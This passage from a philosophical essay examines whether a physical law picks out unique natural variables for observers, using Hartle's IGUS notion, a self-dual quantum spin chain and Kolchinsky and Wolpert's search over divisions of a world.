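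The circle between V and O is therefore harmless if only one pair fits. The law of motion would determine the observers and their variables together, and a natural variable would be one that belongs to the pair. If several pairs fit, observers of each kind could truthfully say that they need their own variables. To call one set natural, we would have to choose between the pairs, which is the choice that the embedded-observer reply was supposed to remove. Soto suggests that observers could be built on what looks like noise to us, which amounts to claiming that more than one pair fits.

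Physics has at least one exact example of a law that fits two vocabularies. It governs a long row of two-state quantum systems, each of which tends both to match its neighbours and to flip between 0 and 1. We can describe the row by listing the systems' states or by listing whether each neighbouring pair matches. Flipping one system changes two neighbouring entries in the second list, while matching concerns only one entry. If the two tendencies are equally strong, and we describe the entries in the second list by + and − instead of 0 and 1, the law has exactly the same form in both vocabularies, except at the ends of the row. Any pattern that can exist in the first vocabulary therefore has a counterpart in the second, but some of the counterpart's simplest variables involve a long stretch of the original row.

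A row like this is much too simple to contain an observer, and most laws don't have such a convenient symmetry. Still, the example shows that a simple, local law doesn't always single out one vocabulary. It also offers some support for the defender's position, because the energy in a long stretch of the row is almost the same quantity in both vocabularies. The variables that differ are finer-grained, and averages of energy over regions are among the variables Hartle used to build the familiar world.

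A defender also has to say how much two pairs must differ to count as distinct. Hartle (2021) defines an IGUS's "Reality" as the features of its model of the world that it can rely on to act productively. He accepts that there are many Realities, since there are many IGUSes in different environments, and that Realities change as IGUSes learn. But he treats all his examples of IGUSes, from bacteria to thermostats, as features of the same quasiclassical realm. A bacterium that follows sugar and a person who reads a barometer track different things, but the amount of sugar and the pressure both depend on what is in small regions of space.

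A defender could therefore claim that only this shared set of variables is unique, and allow different observers to use different parts of it. This claim would exclude the parity of a digit in a molecule's speed. It would not decide between Alice's variables and Bob's in the two-gas case, because both describe what is in a region. It would also be weaker than Wentworth's original conjecture that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

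Even the weaker claim needs a definition of O that doesn't already contain V, which rules out Hartle's requirement that observers be localized. Of the definitions above, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's search comes closest to meeting this condition, since it can score any division of the world. In the four-state world it found two winning divisions, although a defender could reasonably count them as one, since each is the other shifted by one step.
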